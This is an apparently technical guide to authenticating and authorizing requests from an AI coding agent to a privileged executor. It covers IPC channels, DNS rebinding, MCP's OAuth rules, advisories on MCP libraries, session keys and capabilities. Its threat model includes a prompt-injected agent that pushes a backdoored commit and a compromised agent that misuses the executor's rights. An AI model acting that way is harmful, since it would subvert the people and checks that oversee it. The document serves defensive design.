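Virtual-machine sockets (vsock) connect a virtual machine to its host without using a network. An address consists of a machine number and a port number. The host's kernel can verify which virtual machine opened a connection, but not which account inside it did, so the executor has to treat the whole virtual machine as one client. That suits an agent that has a virtual machine to itself, because a compromised agent may control everything in it anyway.

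With shared memory, the kernel gives two processes access to the same region of memory, so neither has to copy data to the other. This is the quickest way to move large amounts of data, but the agent process could alter a request after the executor checks it and before it acts on it. The executor can prevent this by copying the request into its own memory before checking it, which gives up most of the speed advantage. There is no reason to use shared memory for a small edit.

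### How the channels compare

The speeds in the table are a rough ranking, because timings vary with the machine, operating system and message size. Speed should rarely determine the choice of channel, because a small message normally makes a local round trip in well under a millisecond, while a call to the model often takes seconds.

| Channel | Who can connect | Does the kernel vouch for the peer? | Reach across containers and virtual machines | Main failure | Speed |
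|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited pipe | Only processes that received an end | No; the launcher has to know | Containers, if the launcher sets it up | Both programs run under one account | Fast |
| Socket pair | Only processes that received an end | It reports the creator's account | Containers, if the launcher sets it up | Both programs run under one account | Fast |
| Unix domain socket with a path | Accounts that the permissions admit | Yes | Containers that mount the directory | Loose permissions on the file or directory | Fast |
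| Unix domain socket with an abstract name | Any account in the same network namespace | Yes | Containers that share the host's network | Permissions have no effect | Fast |
| Windows named pipe | Accounts on the access list, possibly from other machines | Yes | Other Windows machines, by name | Open access list, or a false server that claims the name | Fast |
| macOS XPC | Programs that can look up the service | Yes | None | The service accepts callers without checking them | Fast |
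| Virtual-machine socket | Programs in a virtual machine that has one | For the machine, not the program | Between a virtual machine and its host | All programs inside look alike | Somewhat slower |
| Shared memory | Processes that can map the region | No | Containers, with some setup | A request changes after the check | Fastest for large data |
| TCP or HTTP on loopback | Any local program, and web pages through a browser | No | Needs extra network setup | Builders treat it as private | Slowest, but still quick |

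### Why "localhost" is not private

A loopback address is a network address that a machine uses to reach itself, usually 127.0.0.1, which is named `localhost`. A server listens on a numbered port at that address, and a client connects to the port. This channel is attractive because the same code works locally and across the internet, and almost every programming language supports HTTP.

Bui and colleagues explain that any local process, whichever account it runs under, can connect to a server listening on 127.0.0.1. Developers think of this channel as private, probably because the data does not leave the machine. The operating system stops unauthorized processes from eavesdropping on a connection, but it offers no access list for ports, so the programs have to authenticate each other, just as they would over the internet.

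The password manager RoboForm had an app that communicated with its browser extension over loopback without authentication, so another user's program could connect and collect everything in the vault. Of the 13 applications in which Bui and colleagues report weaknesses, nine used network sockets, three used Windows named pipes and one used USB. These were case studies, several chosen because they handle passwords, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such faults are. The researchers also found that developers of cloud-storage programs had been more careful.

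Ports are also vulnerable to false servers, because any process can listen on a free port numbered 1024 or higher. The password manager Dashlane's app kept out false clients by checking the extension's identifier, the browser's code signature and the user who owned the browser process. But the extension couldn't check the app, since code inside a browser can't make the necessary system calls. The two encrypted their messages with keys derived from a constant that anyone could read in the extension's code. A false app could therefore take the port first and receive what the extension sent.

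Bui and colleagues also found many programs that move to another port when their usual one is taken. This lets an attacker hold the usual port and relay messages to the real server on the other one. An executor should stop with an error if its port is taken.

Separating an agent from its executor assumes that the agent, a local process, may be hostile. This design is incompatible with a common view, reported by Bui and colleagues, that an attacker who can run a process on a computer can always find a path to administrator rights. Many security experts would therefore consider it pointless to secure the local channel. Whatever the merits of that view for a personal laptop, giving the agent its own account turns even a single developer's laptop into a multi-user computer.

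A compromised agent could therefore also connect from the `agent` account to the developer's test database, or to any other tool listening on loopback. The sandbox around the agent process should block loopback connections, which is simpler if the executor doesn't use them.

### How a web page reaches a local server

A browser is a local program too, and it runs code from every site its user visits. Browsers apply a same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as `https`), site name and port. The policy only partly protects a local server, because a page can still send certain simple requests to another origin, even though it can't read the reply. An attacker may not need the reply if the request makes an executor change something.

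*DNS rebinding* gets around the restriction on reading as well. DNS is the system that translates site names into network addresses, and the owner of a name decides which address it gives. In outline, the attack works like this:

1. The developer opens a page on a hostile site. DNS gives the address of the attacker's server, and the page loads.
2. The attacker changes the DNS answer for the same name to 127.0.0.1.
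3. A script in the page sends a request to its own site's name. The browser now delivers it to the developer's machine.

The name is still the same, so the browser treats the local server as part of the hostile site and lets the script read its replies. CVEfeed's *CAPEC-276* attributes this to browsers defining security zones by name, which puts two addresses with the same name in the same zone.

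The local server can detect a rebinding attack from two headers, the labelled lines at the top of an HTTP request. `Host` holds the hostname that the browser requested, and `Origin` holds the site that the page came from. The browser sets both headers, so the page's script can't forge them. In a rebinding attack, both contain the hostile site's name, so a server that accepts only its own local names in `Host` and only known sites in `Origin` will reject the request.

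Other programs can put any value in a header, though, so the executor needs more than one defence. It should listen only on 127.0.0.1. The address 0.0.0.0 makes a server listen on every network interface, including the one connected to the office Wi-Fi. Developers often choose it so that a container, which has its own loopback address, can reach the server. The executor should also require a secret with each request.

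| Defence | Page in the developer's browser | Program under another local account | Another machine on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check `Host` and `Origin` | Stops it | No effect, since the program can forge both | No effect, since the machine can forge both |
| Listen on 127.0.0.1 only | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Require a secret | Stops it unless the page can obtain the secret | Stops it unless the program can read the secret | Stops it unless the secret leaks, for example over unencrypted HTTP |

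The secret protects against the most kinds of attack, but it can leak, and a client that connects to a fake server will reveal it. The header check and the choice of address take a few lines of code and still work after a leak.

### What MCP requires, and what its libraries did

MCP has two standard transports, stdio and Streamable HTTP. With Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process that can serve several clients. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to validate `Origin` on every incoming connection and to answer an invalid `Origin` with "403 Forbidden". It only recommends listening on 127.0.0.1 and authenticating connections. The protocol's November 2025 revision had the same rules on `Origin` and the listening address.

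For an executor, authentication should take priority over the `Origin` check. The check is mandatory but stops only web pages, while authentication, which is only recommended, also stops other programs on the machine. Requests with no `Origin` header have to pass the check because ordinary programs don't send one. The July 2026 revision made the check more reliable by removing the endpoint that answered GET requests. Every message from a client is now a POST, and browsers attach `Origin` to a POST even when they treat the request as going to the page's own site.

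The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* goes a little further than the transport rules, suggesting that a local server using HTTP require an authorization token, or use Unix domain sockets or another IPC mechanism with restricted access.

Several MCP libraries nevertheless left the header checks out or switched them off:

- The official Rust library did not check `Host` before version 1.4.0, released on 9 April 2026. Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* describes the gap as a violation of the protocol's own security guidance, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42559* gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10.
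- The Python library had protection against rebinding but did not enable it by default, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f*. A server was exposed if it ran on localhost over HTTP without authentication.
- Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6* reports the same default in the Go library, which now enables the protection for servers on localhost.
- The Ruby library `mcp` checked neither header before version 0.23.0, according to DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026), published on 30 July 2026.

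The advisories for Rust, Python and Go all state that stdio servers were unaffected. Upgrading does not always remove the vulnerability. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server whose fix added a list of permitted hosts but set it to `*`, meaning any host, to avoid breaking existing installations. MySQL's developers had kept their pipe open for the same reason. The MCP server instead prints a warning at startup. Anyone who puts an executor behind such a library should set the permitted hosts and origins explicitly and test that a request with a wrong name fails.

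### The unprotected proxy in MCP Inspector

Developers use MCP Inspector to test and debug MCP servers. It has a web interface and a local proxy that starts MCP servers and communicates with them over stdio. The proxy starts each server by running a command, so anyone who can control the proxy can run programs under the developer's account.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate the page that sent it requests. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) identifies this as the reason unauthenticated requests could launch commands. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports that in a typical installation, the web interface listened on 127.0.0.1, but the proxy, the component that could start programs, listened on 0.0.0.0 and accepted requests from any origin.

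The security company Tenable, which reported the flaw, found that visiting a malicious website was enough to compromise a developer's workstation completely. The tool had more than 38,000 downloads a week. The flaw was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and its record dates from 13 June 2025.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* lists three changes in version 0.14.1. The proxy now generates a random token at startup and requires it in every request, validates `Origin`, and listens on 127.0.0.1 by default. Developers can still turn the token off with the `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH` environment variable.

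Even with the token, a proxy of this kind remains attractive to attackers. The Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker who runs a script inside the client's own web page can take the token and send authenticated requests. It recommends sandboxing the programs that a proxy starts and requiring further authorization for dangerous commands.

Part of the damage came from what the proxy could do. A stranger who reached the shop's executor could do serious harm by misusing its three operations, but no request could name an arbitrary command for it to run.

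### A Unix domain socket for the web shop

The shop's executor is a long-running service under its own account, on a machine where the developer also browses the web. A Unix domain socket with a path suits it best. Web pages can't connect to one directly, the file system limits which accounts can, and the kernel identifies the account that does. The permissions could look like this:

```text
drwx--x---  executor  shop-agent  /run/shop-executor
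srw-rw----  executor  shop-agent  /run/shop-executor/requests.sock
```

The columns show the permissions, the owner, the group and the path. The `agent` account is the only member of the group `shop-agent`. It can enter the directory and connect to the socket, but it can't delete or replace the socket file. Other ordinary accounts can't enter the directory.

The sandbox for `make test`, which runs the assistant's own edits, should not include the directory that holds the executor's socket. A web shop's tests may well start a web server and connect to it over loopback. Because the executor listens on a Unix socket, the sandbox can give the tests a private loopback without letting them reach the executor.

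The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not include Unix sockets among its standard transports, but it permits them as a custom transport and recommends the same one-message-per-line format as stdio. An existing client that supports only stdio can therefore launch a small relay that copies lines between its standard streams and the socket. The relay runs under the `agent` account with no additional rights, so a compromised agent gains nothing by replacing it.

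A different setting would call for a different channel:

- If the executor starts a fresh agent process for each task, a socket pair is simpler and leaves no address for anyone else to find.
- On Windows, a named pipe with a strict access list takes the socket's place, and the agent process should check who owns the server end.
- If the agent runs in a virtual machine and the executor on the host, a virtual-machine socket avoids opening a network port.
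- If the client has to run in a browser, loopback HTTP may be the only choice, and the executor then needs the header checks, the 127.0.0.1 address and a secret together.
- If agents on several machines share one executor, the requests have to cross a network, and the connection needs encryption and authentication in both directions.

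## How does the executor know who is asking?

The shop's socket accepts connections only from the `agent` account, which shuts out most programs on the machine. But suppose two developers share that machine. Ines's assistant is repairing the tests, and Tom's is preparing a release, with permission to push to a branch called `release`. Both assistants run under `agent`, so when a `push` request arrives, the executor can't determine from the account which assistant sent it or whose permissions apply.

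The executor therefore has three questions to answer, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Answer in the example | Evidence | Result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which process is it? | A program under the `agent` account | The kernel's record of the connection | Some other local program sends requests |
| Which session does it belong to? | `s-4f2a`, the test repair | A secret that only this session holds | Tom's assistant relies on the test results of Ines's task |
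| On whose behalf does it act? | Ines | The executor's record of who started the session | A request runs with Tom's permissions |

### What the kernel reports about the other end

On Linux, a program can read the `SO_PEERCRED` option on a Unix domain socket to get the process ID, user ID and group ID of the process at the other end. The kernel supplies these IDs, so the agent process can't falsify them. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, the manual page for a function that returns the same user and group IDs, calls the mechanism reliable. Neither side can influence what the other sees, except by connecting or listening under a different account.

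The executor knows only which process opened the connection. That process can then pass the open socket to another process, or start a command that inherits it. Requests from that command look exactly like requests from the agent process.

The user ID also can't distinguish between programs running under `agent`, because they all share it. According to Linux man-pages' *SO_PEERSEC(2const)*, Linux can also report the peer's security context. This is a label that an access-control system such as SELinux attaches to a process, and it can distinguish between two programs that share an account.

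The executor should base its decision on the caller's account, though it can safely log the process number. It could also use the number to look up which program file the process is running and accept only the assistant's, but this check can approve the wrong program. The kernel reuses process numbers, so if the process that connected has exited by the time the executor looks, the number may belong to an unrelated program. A process can also replace its own program with another and keep its number. Since version 6.5, Linux can also give the executor a reference to the connecting process itself, which always refers to that same process.

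macOS handles this with an audit token, a record that the kernel attaches to a message. It holds the sender's user, group and process number, plus a version number that distinguishes successive uses of the same process number. A service that checks a caller's code signature should look the caller up by audit token and not by process number. Recent versions of macOS can also enforce a code-signing requirement on the connection, which spares the developer from writing the check.

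On Windows, a named-pipe server can look up the client's process number, but this has the same weakness. It can also impersonate the client: one of its threads briefly takes on the client's identity, reads which account that is, and switches back. The server must check that the impersonation succeeded, because otherwise the thread still has the executor's identity and reads the executor's account instead of the client's.

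### A session key and a tag on every message

The simplest way to tell Ines's assistant from Tom's is to run each task under its own account and let the kernel do the work. Where that is impractical, the executor can give each session a secret key. A task would then start like this:

1. Ines runs a start command under her own account. The command connects to a launcher, a small trusted program that has the right to start programs under `agent`. The launcher learns from the kernel that the caller is Ines.
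2. The launcher asks the executor to open a session for her. The executor accepts this operation only from the launcher's account. It records Ines as the user, chooses the identifier `s-4f2a` and generates 32 random bytes as the session key.
3. The launcher writes the key into an anonymous pipe and starts the agent process with the reading end already open, as an inherited file descriptor.
4. The agent process reads the key into memory and closes the pipe, so that no command it starts later can inherit it.

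The pipe avoids some common leaks. Other accounts can often see a program's command line, child processes normally inherit environment variables, and a key in a file stays there until somebody deletes it.

The agent process never sends the key. It uses it to compute a tag for each message:

```text
tag = HMAC(key, session, counter, body)
```

HMAC is a standard construction that turns a key and a message into a short tag by means of a hash function. Anyone who has the key can recompute the tag. Without it, producing the right tag for a new or altered message is infeasible. In Python, the calculation takes a few lines:

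```python
import hashlib, hmac, struct

def make_tag(key, session, counter, body):
    name = session.encode()
    message = (struct.pack(">H", len(name)) + name
               + struct.pack(">Q", counter) + body)
    return hmac.new(key, message, hashlib.sha256).digest()
```

The code prefixes the session name with its length and gives the counter exactly eight bytes. If it just joined the fields, session `s-1` with counter 23 and session `s-12` with counter 3 could produce the same message and so the same tag. `body` holds the exact bytes that the agent process sends. The executor should check the tag on those bytes before it parses the JSON, because two programs can write the same data as different JSON, and because messages with invalid tags then never reach the parser. It should also compare tags with a function that takes the same time wherever they differ, such as Python's `hmac.compare_digest`.

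The counter starts at 1 and goes up by one with each message. Suppose the executor has handled seven messages and expects number 8, which is a request to push to `fix-tests`.

| What arrives | Does the tag match? | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| The push, with counter 8 | Yes | Processes it and now expects 9 |
| A copy of the same message | Yes | Refuses it, because 8 is used up |
| The copy, with its counter changed to 9 | No | Refuses it |
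| A new message 9 with a different branch and the old tag | No | Refuses it |
| A genuine message 10, although 9 never arrived | Yes | Stops the session, because a message is missing |

Without the counter, the request in the second row would succeed. Anyone with a copy of the push, say from a debugging log, could make the executor repeat it after the branch had changed. If the executor restarts and loses the counter, it must also discard the session's key, or every old message becomes valid again. Requests that travel over several connections can arrive out of order, so the executor then has to record which recent numbers it has received instead of requiring the next one.

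The tag and the counter matter more when messages pass through a relay or gateway, or travel over loopback HTTP, than they do on a direct Unix domain socket. On a direct socket, the kernel already delivers the bytes in order and no other ordinary program can alter them on the way, so the key mainly identifies the session.

Sessions also stay separate only if their processes cannot read each other's memory. Two agent processes under one account may be able to attach to each other as debuggers, depending on how the machine is set up. If so, Tom's assistant could copy Ines's key if it were compromised. This is the main reason to prefer a separate account for each task.

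### What happens if the key leaks

An agent process might leak its key through a crash report or a log line. Whoever finds the key can produce valid tags for any request in that session, and the executor cannot detect the second sender from the tags.

The counter can at least expose the theft. If the thief sends message 9, the real agent process sends its own message 9 a little later, and the executor refuses it. The executor should then end the session, because letting the agent process retry with a higher number would ignore the evidence of theft. But by then the thief's request has already run, and the theft may go undetected if the agent process has nothing more to send.

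A stolen key exposes only one session, and only until the executor deletes the key at the end of the task. The thief must also be able to connect, so a key found in a crash report is useless without access to the `agent` account. The executor should therefore keep checking the account even when each message carries a tag.

The model does not need the key, because the code that sends requests can add the tag after the model produces its tool call. If the key were in the model's context, a prompt injection could get the model to repeat it in a commit message or a web request.

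### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Many systems use a simpler method than tags, in which the client sends a secret string with each request and the server accepts the request if the string is right. This string is a *bearer token*, a credential that works for whoever holds it. MCP Inspector now requires a random token of this kind. The session key above works by *proof of possession*, in which the client shows that it has a secret without sending it.

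| Event | With a bearer token | With proof of possession |
|---|---|---|
| A log or proxy records a request | A reader can send any request until the token expires | A reader has one tagged message, which the counter makes useless once it has run |
| The client connects to a false server | The false server obtains the token | The false server can pass on that one message, unaltered, at most once |
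| A thief copies the client's memory | The thief has the token | The thief has the key |
| Someone compromises the agent process | Its requests are valid | Its requests are valid |

The only difference is in the first two rows. These rows describe common accidents, so proof of possession is worthwhile wherever requests pass through other software.

Web services have two standard ways to tie a token to a key held by the client. With mutual TLS, the token works only over an encrypted connection that the client opened with its own certificate. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short proof for each request, covering the request's method and address, the time and the token. A thief who has only the token therefore can't use it. The proof doesn't cover the body, so the arguments there still depend on the connection's encryption for protection. The shop's tag also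 covers the body.

Bearer tokens remain popular because they need only one header line, with no counters or clocks to synchronize. They are a reasonable choice for a single assistant that talks directly to an executor it has identified, provided nothing logs the tokens.

### What MCP requires over HTTP

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to a user's account without giving it the user's password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is based on a draft of OAuth 2.1. A client gets access roughly as follows:

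1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers "401 Unauthorized" and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that asks for the user's consent and issues tokens.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The link states which MCP server the token is for. It also contains a value derived from a one-time secret that the client has just made up.
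3. The user logs in and agrees, and the browser brings a short code back to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and shows the one-time secret. A thief who saw only the code can't redeem it. This safeguard is called PKCE.
5. The client puts the token in a header of every HTTP request. The token must never appear in a web address, where logs and browser histories would keep it.

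The token identifies the user and the client that the user approved. It doesn't identify a task, so a server that keeps a record for each task has to check the task's handle against the token on every call.

The server must verify that the authorization server issued the token for this particular MCP server. Suppose Ines also uses a weather service that offers tools over MCP. If any server accepted any valid token, the weather service could take the token her assistant sends it and use it at the shop's executor. With this check, the shop's executor rejects that token because it was issued for a different server. Clients must name the server they want a token for even if the authorization server doesn't support this feature, but the protection only works fully if it does.

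An MCP server may not pass on a client's token either. If the executor needs to call the repository host, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires it to use a separate token issued by the host's authorization server. If the executor forwarded the client's token instead, the host would have to accept a token meant for the executor. Keeping the second token away from the agent process is a separate problem. The rules on named servers and on other tokens were already in the previous revision.

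The July revision added a defence for clients that deal with several authorization servers. Joe DeCock's *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* describes the *mix-up attack*, in which a hostile authorization server sends the user's browser on to an honest one. The user logs in there, and the client then sends the resulting code to the hostile server, which it has recorded as the one where the process began. To prevent this, the honest server adds its name to the reply, and the client must now compare any name in the reply with the one it expected. Honest servers don't yet have to include their names, so the defence has a gap until a later revision makes this compulsory.

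All of this still produces a bearer token. Under the specification, authorization servers should keep tokens short-lived, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one but doesn't prevent the theft.

### Why standard input and output are exempt

Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that use HTTP and support authorization should follow the OAuth rules, while servers that use standard input and output should take credentials from the environment instead. This exemption goes back to the protocol's original setting, which the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP, describes as a single application communicating with a server process on the same machine. The client starts that server and holds the only channel to it, so an OAuth token would give the server no new information.

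This reasoning holds when both programs run under one account and trust each other. It doesn't apply to the shop's executor, which has more rights than its caller and several possible callers. The exemption doesn't cover the shop anyway, because its Unix domain socket is a custom transport, for which the specification requires only established good practice. Using the kernel's report on the caller and a key for each session would be a sensible way to meet that requirement.

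### How well real servers authenticate

Three studies from 2026 examined how MCP servers identify their callers. They show which parts builders get wrong, though none looked at a design like the shop's.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 proved to be live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone query a company's internal customer database of more than 5,000 records.

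They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth, using a tool that observed and altered the login traffic, and checked every alert by hand. All 119 had at least one flaw. The total they give is 325, although their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335. The three most common were these:

- In 114 servers, anyone could register a new client and have login codes sent to any address. An attacker could register one, send a user a link to the genuine login page, and receive the code when the user agreed.
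- In 81 servers, the client could leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it, so that a stolen code was enough to get a token.
- In 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would go, so a user had no way to notice that something was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every server they tested, but they chose only servers that let clients register automatically, because they couldn't test the others at scale. The most common flaw lies in automatic registration, so the result is weak evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that showed no sign of offering it. The July revision of MCP deprecates this form of registration in favour of one where the client's identity is a web address that the authorization server can look up.

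In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans in July 2026, drawing on eleven sources such as software registries and certificate logs. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with a program that called their tools. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. He later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. In only one scan did he count the servers that required no credential at all, and he found 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

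The 91.8% is also biased upward because Padilla left out servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, which are the most likely to use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30% of a far larger sample. Neither figure covers local servers or those on private networks.

Padilla's count of 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication is more worrying, because a stranger who reached one could run programs on the machine. He identified these tools largely from their names, descriptions and argument lists, and didn't try harmful commands on them. Within three days, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla worked alone, and he notes that nobody else has checked his manual confirmations.

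The third study, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the problem of Ines and Tom. It describes *caller identity confusion*, in which a server treats one caller's authorization as everyone's. For example, a server might log in to Slack when it starts, keep the login in memory, and then post messages for any program that calls it. No one has to steal a credential or bypass a check, because the server does not verify who is calling.

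Huang and colleagues analysed the source code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers. Their tool finds the point where a tool call enters the program, follows the code to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looks for an authorization check along the way. Where the code was ambiguous, they ran the tool and watched whether the call succeeded. They classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as vulnerable:

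| What the code does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Checks at run time, but relies on shared state or applies the check unevenly | 1,639 |
| Never checks | 1,279 |
| Checks once and reuses the result | 242 |

Some servers fall into more than one row. The figures suggest that having no check at all is a much bigger part of the problem than a cached login. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 unaccounted for.

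The 46.4% figure is based on code patterns, and fewer of these servers are likely to be exploitable. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 well-known projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Their analysis also doesn't distinguish servers that listen on a network from those that communicate only with the program that started them, where a missing check on the caller does much less harm.

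The proposed remedy creates a session when a client connects, ties the credential and the caller's identity to it, and checks each call against that session. The principle is right, but the sample code has two problems. It compares a name supplied by the caller with a stored name, so any caller that knows the name gets in. It also creates the session during MCP's opening handshake, which the July revision removed. A server built to the current protocol has to make the comparison on every request, using an identity it has verified.

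In the shop, the executor would make this mistake if it kept a single variable for all users meaning "the tests have passed" or "a person has approved pushing". A test pass or approval in Ines's session would then also count for Tom's assistant. The executor has to tie each such record to a particular session and user.

### How the agent process checks the executor

The agent process also has to identify the executor, to guard against a false one. On a Unix domain socket, it can get the account at the other end from the kernel, just as the executor does. The kernel returns the account that was in effect when the server began to listen, and the agent process should disconnect if this is not the account it expects.

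Some servers start as the superuser, open their socket and only then switch to an account with fewer rights. Tikhonov (2023) proposed a correction to the Linux manual after confirming that a client of such a server still sees the earlier account. The same happens if the operating system's service manager opens the socket and passes it to the executor. An agent process that expects the account `executor` would then refuse the real executor. Changing the expected account to the superuser keeps most of the protection that removing the check would lose, since an attacker with superuser rights controls the machine anyway. The cleanest solution is for the executor to switch accounts before it listens.

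A session key can serve the same purpose where the kernel can't help, as on loopback HTTP. The executor adds a tag to each reply. The tag covers the number of the request being answered, and the executor computes it with a second key so that nobody can send a request's own tag back as a reply. A false executor doesn't have the key, so the agent process can discard its replies before the model reads them. For an executor on another machine, the agent process usually checks the certificate that the server presents when the encrypted connection opens.

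On Windows, the agent process should check who owns the server end of the pipe. It should also open the pipe with a setting that lets the server identify the agent process but not act under its account.

### Why a compromised agent still passes

None of these checks detects a compromised agent. Suppose the hostile line in the test log causes Ines's assistant to push a commit with a back door. The request comes from the right process under the `agent` account, names session `s-4f2a`, and has the next sequence number and a correct tag. Ines did start the task. Over HTTP, the OAuth token would also be valid. A stronger key or a shorter-lived token wouldn't help, because the agent process itself is sending the request and the attacker hasn't stolen or forged any credential.

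Authentication determines whose rights a bad request can use. The executor will check the push against the permissions of Ines's test repair, so it will refuse a push to a branch that only Tom's release task can push to. The log will show which session the commit came from, and the executor can delete that session's key without interrupting Tom's assistant.

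## What may an authenticated agent ask for?

The executor has authenticated the request as coming from Ines's test repair session. It must still check whether that session may perform this operation on this object. If it checks only whether it can carry out the request itself, it will eventually use its own rights for a caller that lacks them.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

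SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had a licence for the directory, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

The compiler's code had no obvious bug and had been correct until Tymshare added the licence. Hardy finds fault with several checks the compiler might have made. Refusing all names in other directories would break a useful feature. Refusing names in SYSX would block people with a right to write there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to extend the check for each new sensitive file.

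According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources.

The shop's executor could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer adds a `report_file` argument to `run_tests` so that the assistant can choose where the executor saves the test report. The executor's account can write to the executor's log, but the `agent` account can't. A compromised agent names the log as the report file. The kernel allows the write because the executor's account has permission, and the report overwrites the record of what the agent did earlier. Authentication can't prevent this, because the request does come from the agent.

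Tymshare's remedy would work for this argument, because the executor could open the report file with the `agent` account's rights and the kernel would then refuse access. It can't work for `edit_file`, which exists to let the assistant change files that its own account can't write to. The executor therefore has to use its own rights and decide whether to allow each edit.

### Access lists and capabilities

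A system can store Anderson's matrix of programs and objects by column or by row. An *access list* is a column stored with its object. A file, for example, has a list of accounts and what each may do, and the system looks up the caller in that list. A *capability* system stores the rows, so each program holds unforgeable references to the objects it may use and must present an object's reference to use it.

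Under an access list, a request contains only a name, such as a path, and the system accepts it if any of the requesting program's authorities permits the access. GNU's *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation (naming an object) from authorization (having the right to it). A capability both names an object and grants the right to it. Hardy's compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The user couldn't pass it a capability for BILL because the user wouldn't have one.

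Hardy worked for a company whose operating system, KeyKOS, used capabilities throughout, and he reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. He also warns that systems which merely added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the drawbacks of both. Access lists have the practical advantage that an administrator can read one list to see who can reach a file and remove an entry to shut somebody out, whereas capabilities may have spread to programs the administrator doesn't know about.

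The shop runs on Linux, where ordinary files have simple access lists, so its executor can't fully adopt Hardy's capability-based approach. But it can use capabilities at the points where a deputy is most easily confused.

### Passing an open file instead of a path

A process refers to an open file by a small number called a file descriptor. When a process sends one over a Unix domain socket, the kernel gives the receiver its own descriptor for the same open file. With this, the agent process can supply the report file without naming it:

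```python
# Agent process: open the file under the agent account
fd = os.open("/home/agent/report.txt",
             os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT, 0o600)
socket.send_fds(conn, [request], [fd])

# Executor: receive the request and the open file
request, fds, flags, _ = socket.recv_fds(conn, 65536, 1)
```

The kernel checks the `agent` account's rights when the agent process opens the report file, before passing it to the executor. A compromised agent can't redirect the report to the executor's log because the kernel would refuse to open the log for writing, so the executor doesn't need a list of forbidden paths. It should still check that it has received an ordinary file, because writing to a pipe that nobody reads could block it indefinitely.

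The executor can also pass descriptors to the agent process. For example, it could open `src/cart.py` for writing and pass the descriptor, which would let the agent process change that file and no other. However, the executor would no longer see the individual changes, and it couldn't revoke the access. An ordinary request is better for edits that the executor has to check or log. Passing a read-only descriptor carries less risk and suits large logs.

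Open directories are trickier because, on Linux, a process that receives one can look up files from there, but the kernel still checks the process's own account for each file it opens. Passing `/srv/shop` to the agent process would therefore not let it write anything there. If the agent process instead passed a directory to the executor, and the executor created a report in it, the kernel would check the executor's account, which would bring back the confused deputy problem.

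Passing an open directory works well between trusted parts. The executor can open `/srv/shop` once and pass the open directory to a small worker process that carries out the edits for Ines's session. The worker's account needs write access to the project. The worker looks up every path from the directory it received, so the agent can't select a different project by naming it in a request. The worker still has to handle paths that lead out of the directory, which is part of checking a request's contents. FreeBSD has a mode in which a process can open files only through directories it already holds, which makes an open directory a capability in the full sense.

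### Macaroons, or tokens that the holder can narrow

A file descriptor can't represent the right to `push`, because a push is not a file. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that can, built from the same HMAC function that produced the message tags. The token was designed for cloud services, but it works equally well on one machine.

The executor picks a secret key `k` and an identifier `id`, and then chains the restrictions, each HMAC output becoming the key for the next step:

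```text
s0 = HMAC(k, id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, restriction 1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, restriction 2)
...
```

(In the full construction, each step also covers a second field, which is zero for restrictions of this kind.) The token consists of the identifier, the list of restrictions and the last value only. Ines's assistant might receive this one:

```text
id             m-81
restriction 1  session = s-4f2a
restriction 2  operation in {edit_file, run_tests, push}
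restriction 3  time < 18:00
signature      s3
```

Now the assistant starts a sub-agent, a second agent process with its own model loop, to tidy the formatting of `src/cart.py`. The sub-agent has no need to push. The assistant adds three restrictions, using `s3` as the key for the next step, and gives the sub-agent the longer list with `s6`:

```text
restriction 4  operation = edit_file
restriction 5  path = src/cart.py
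restriction 6  time < 14:30
signature      s6
```

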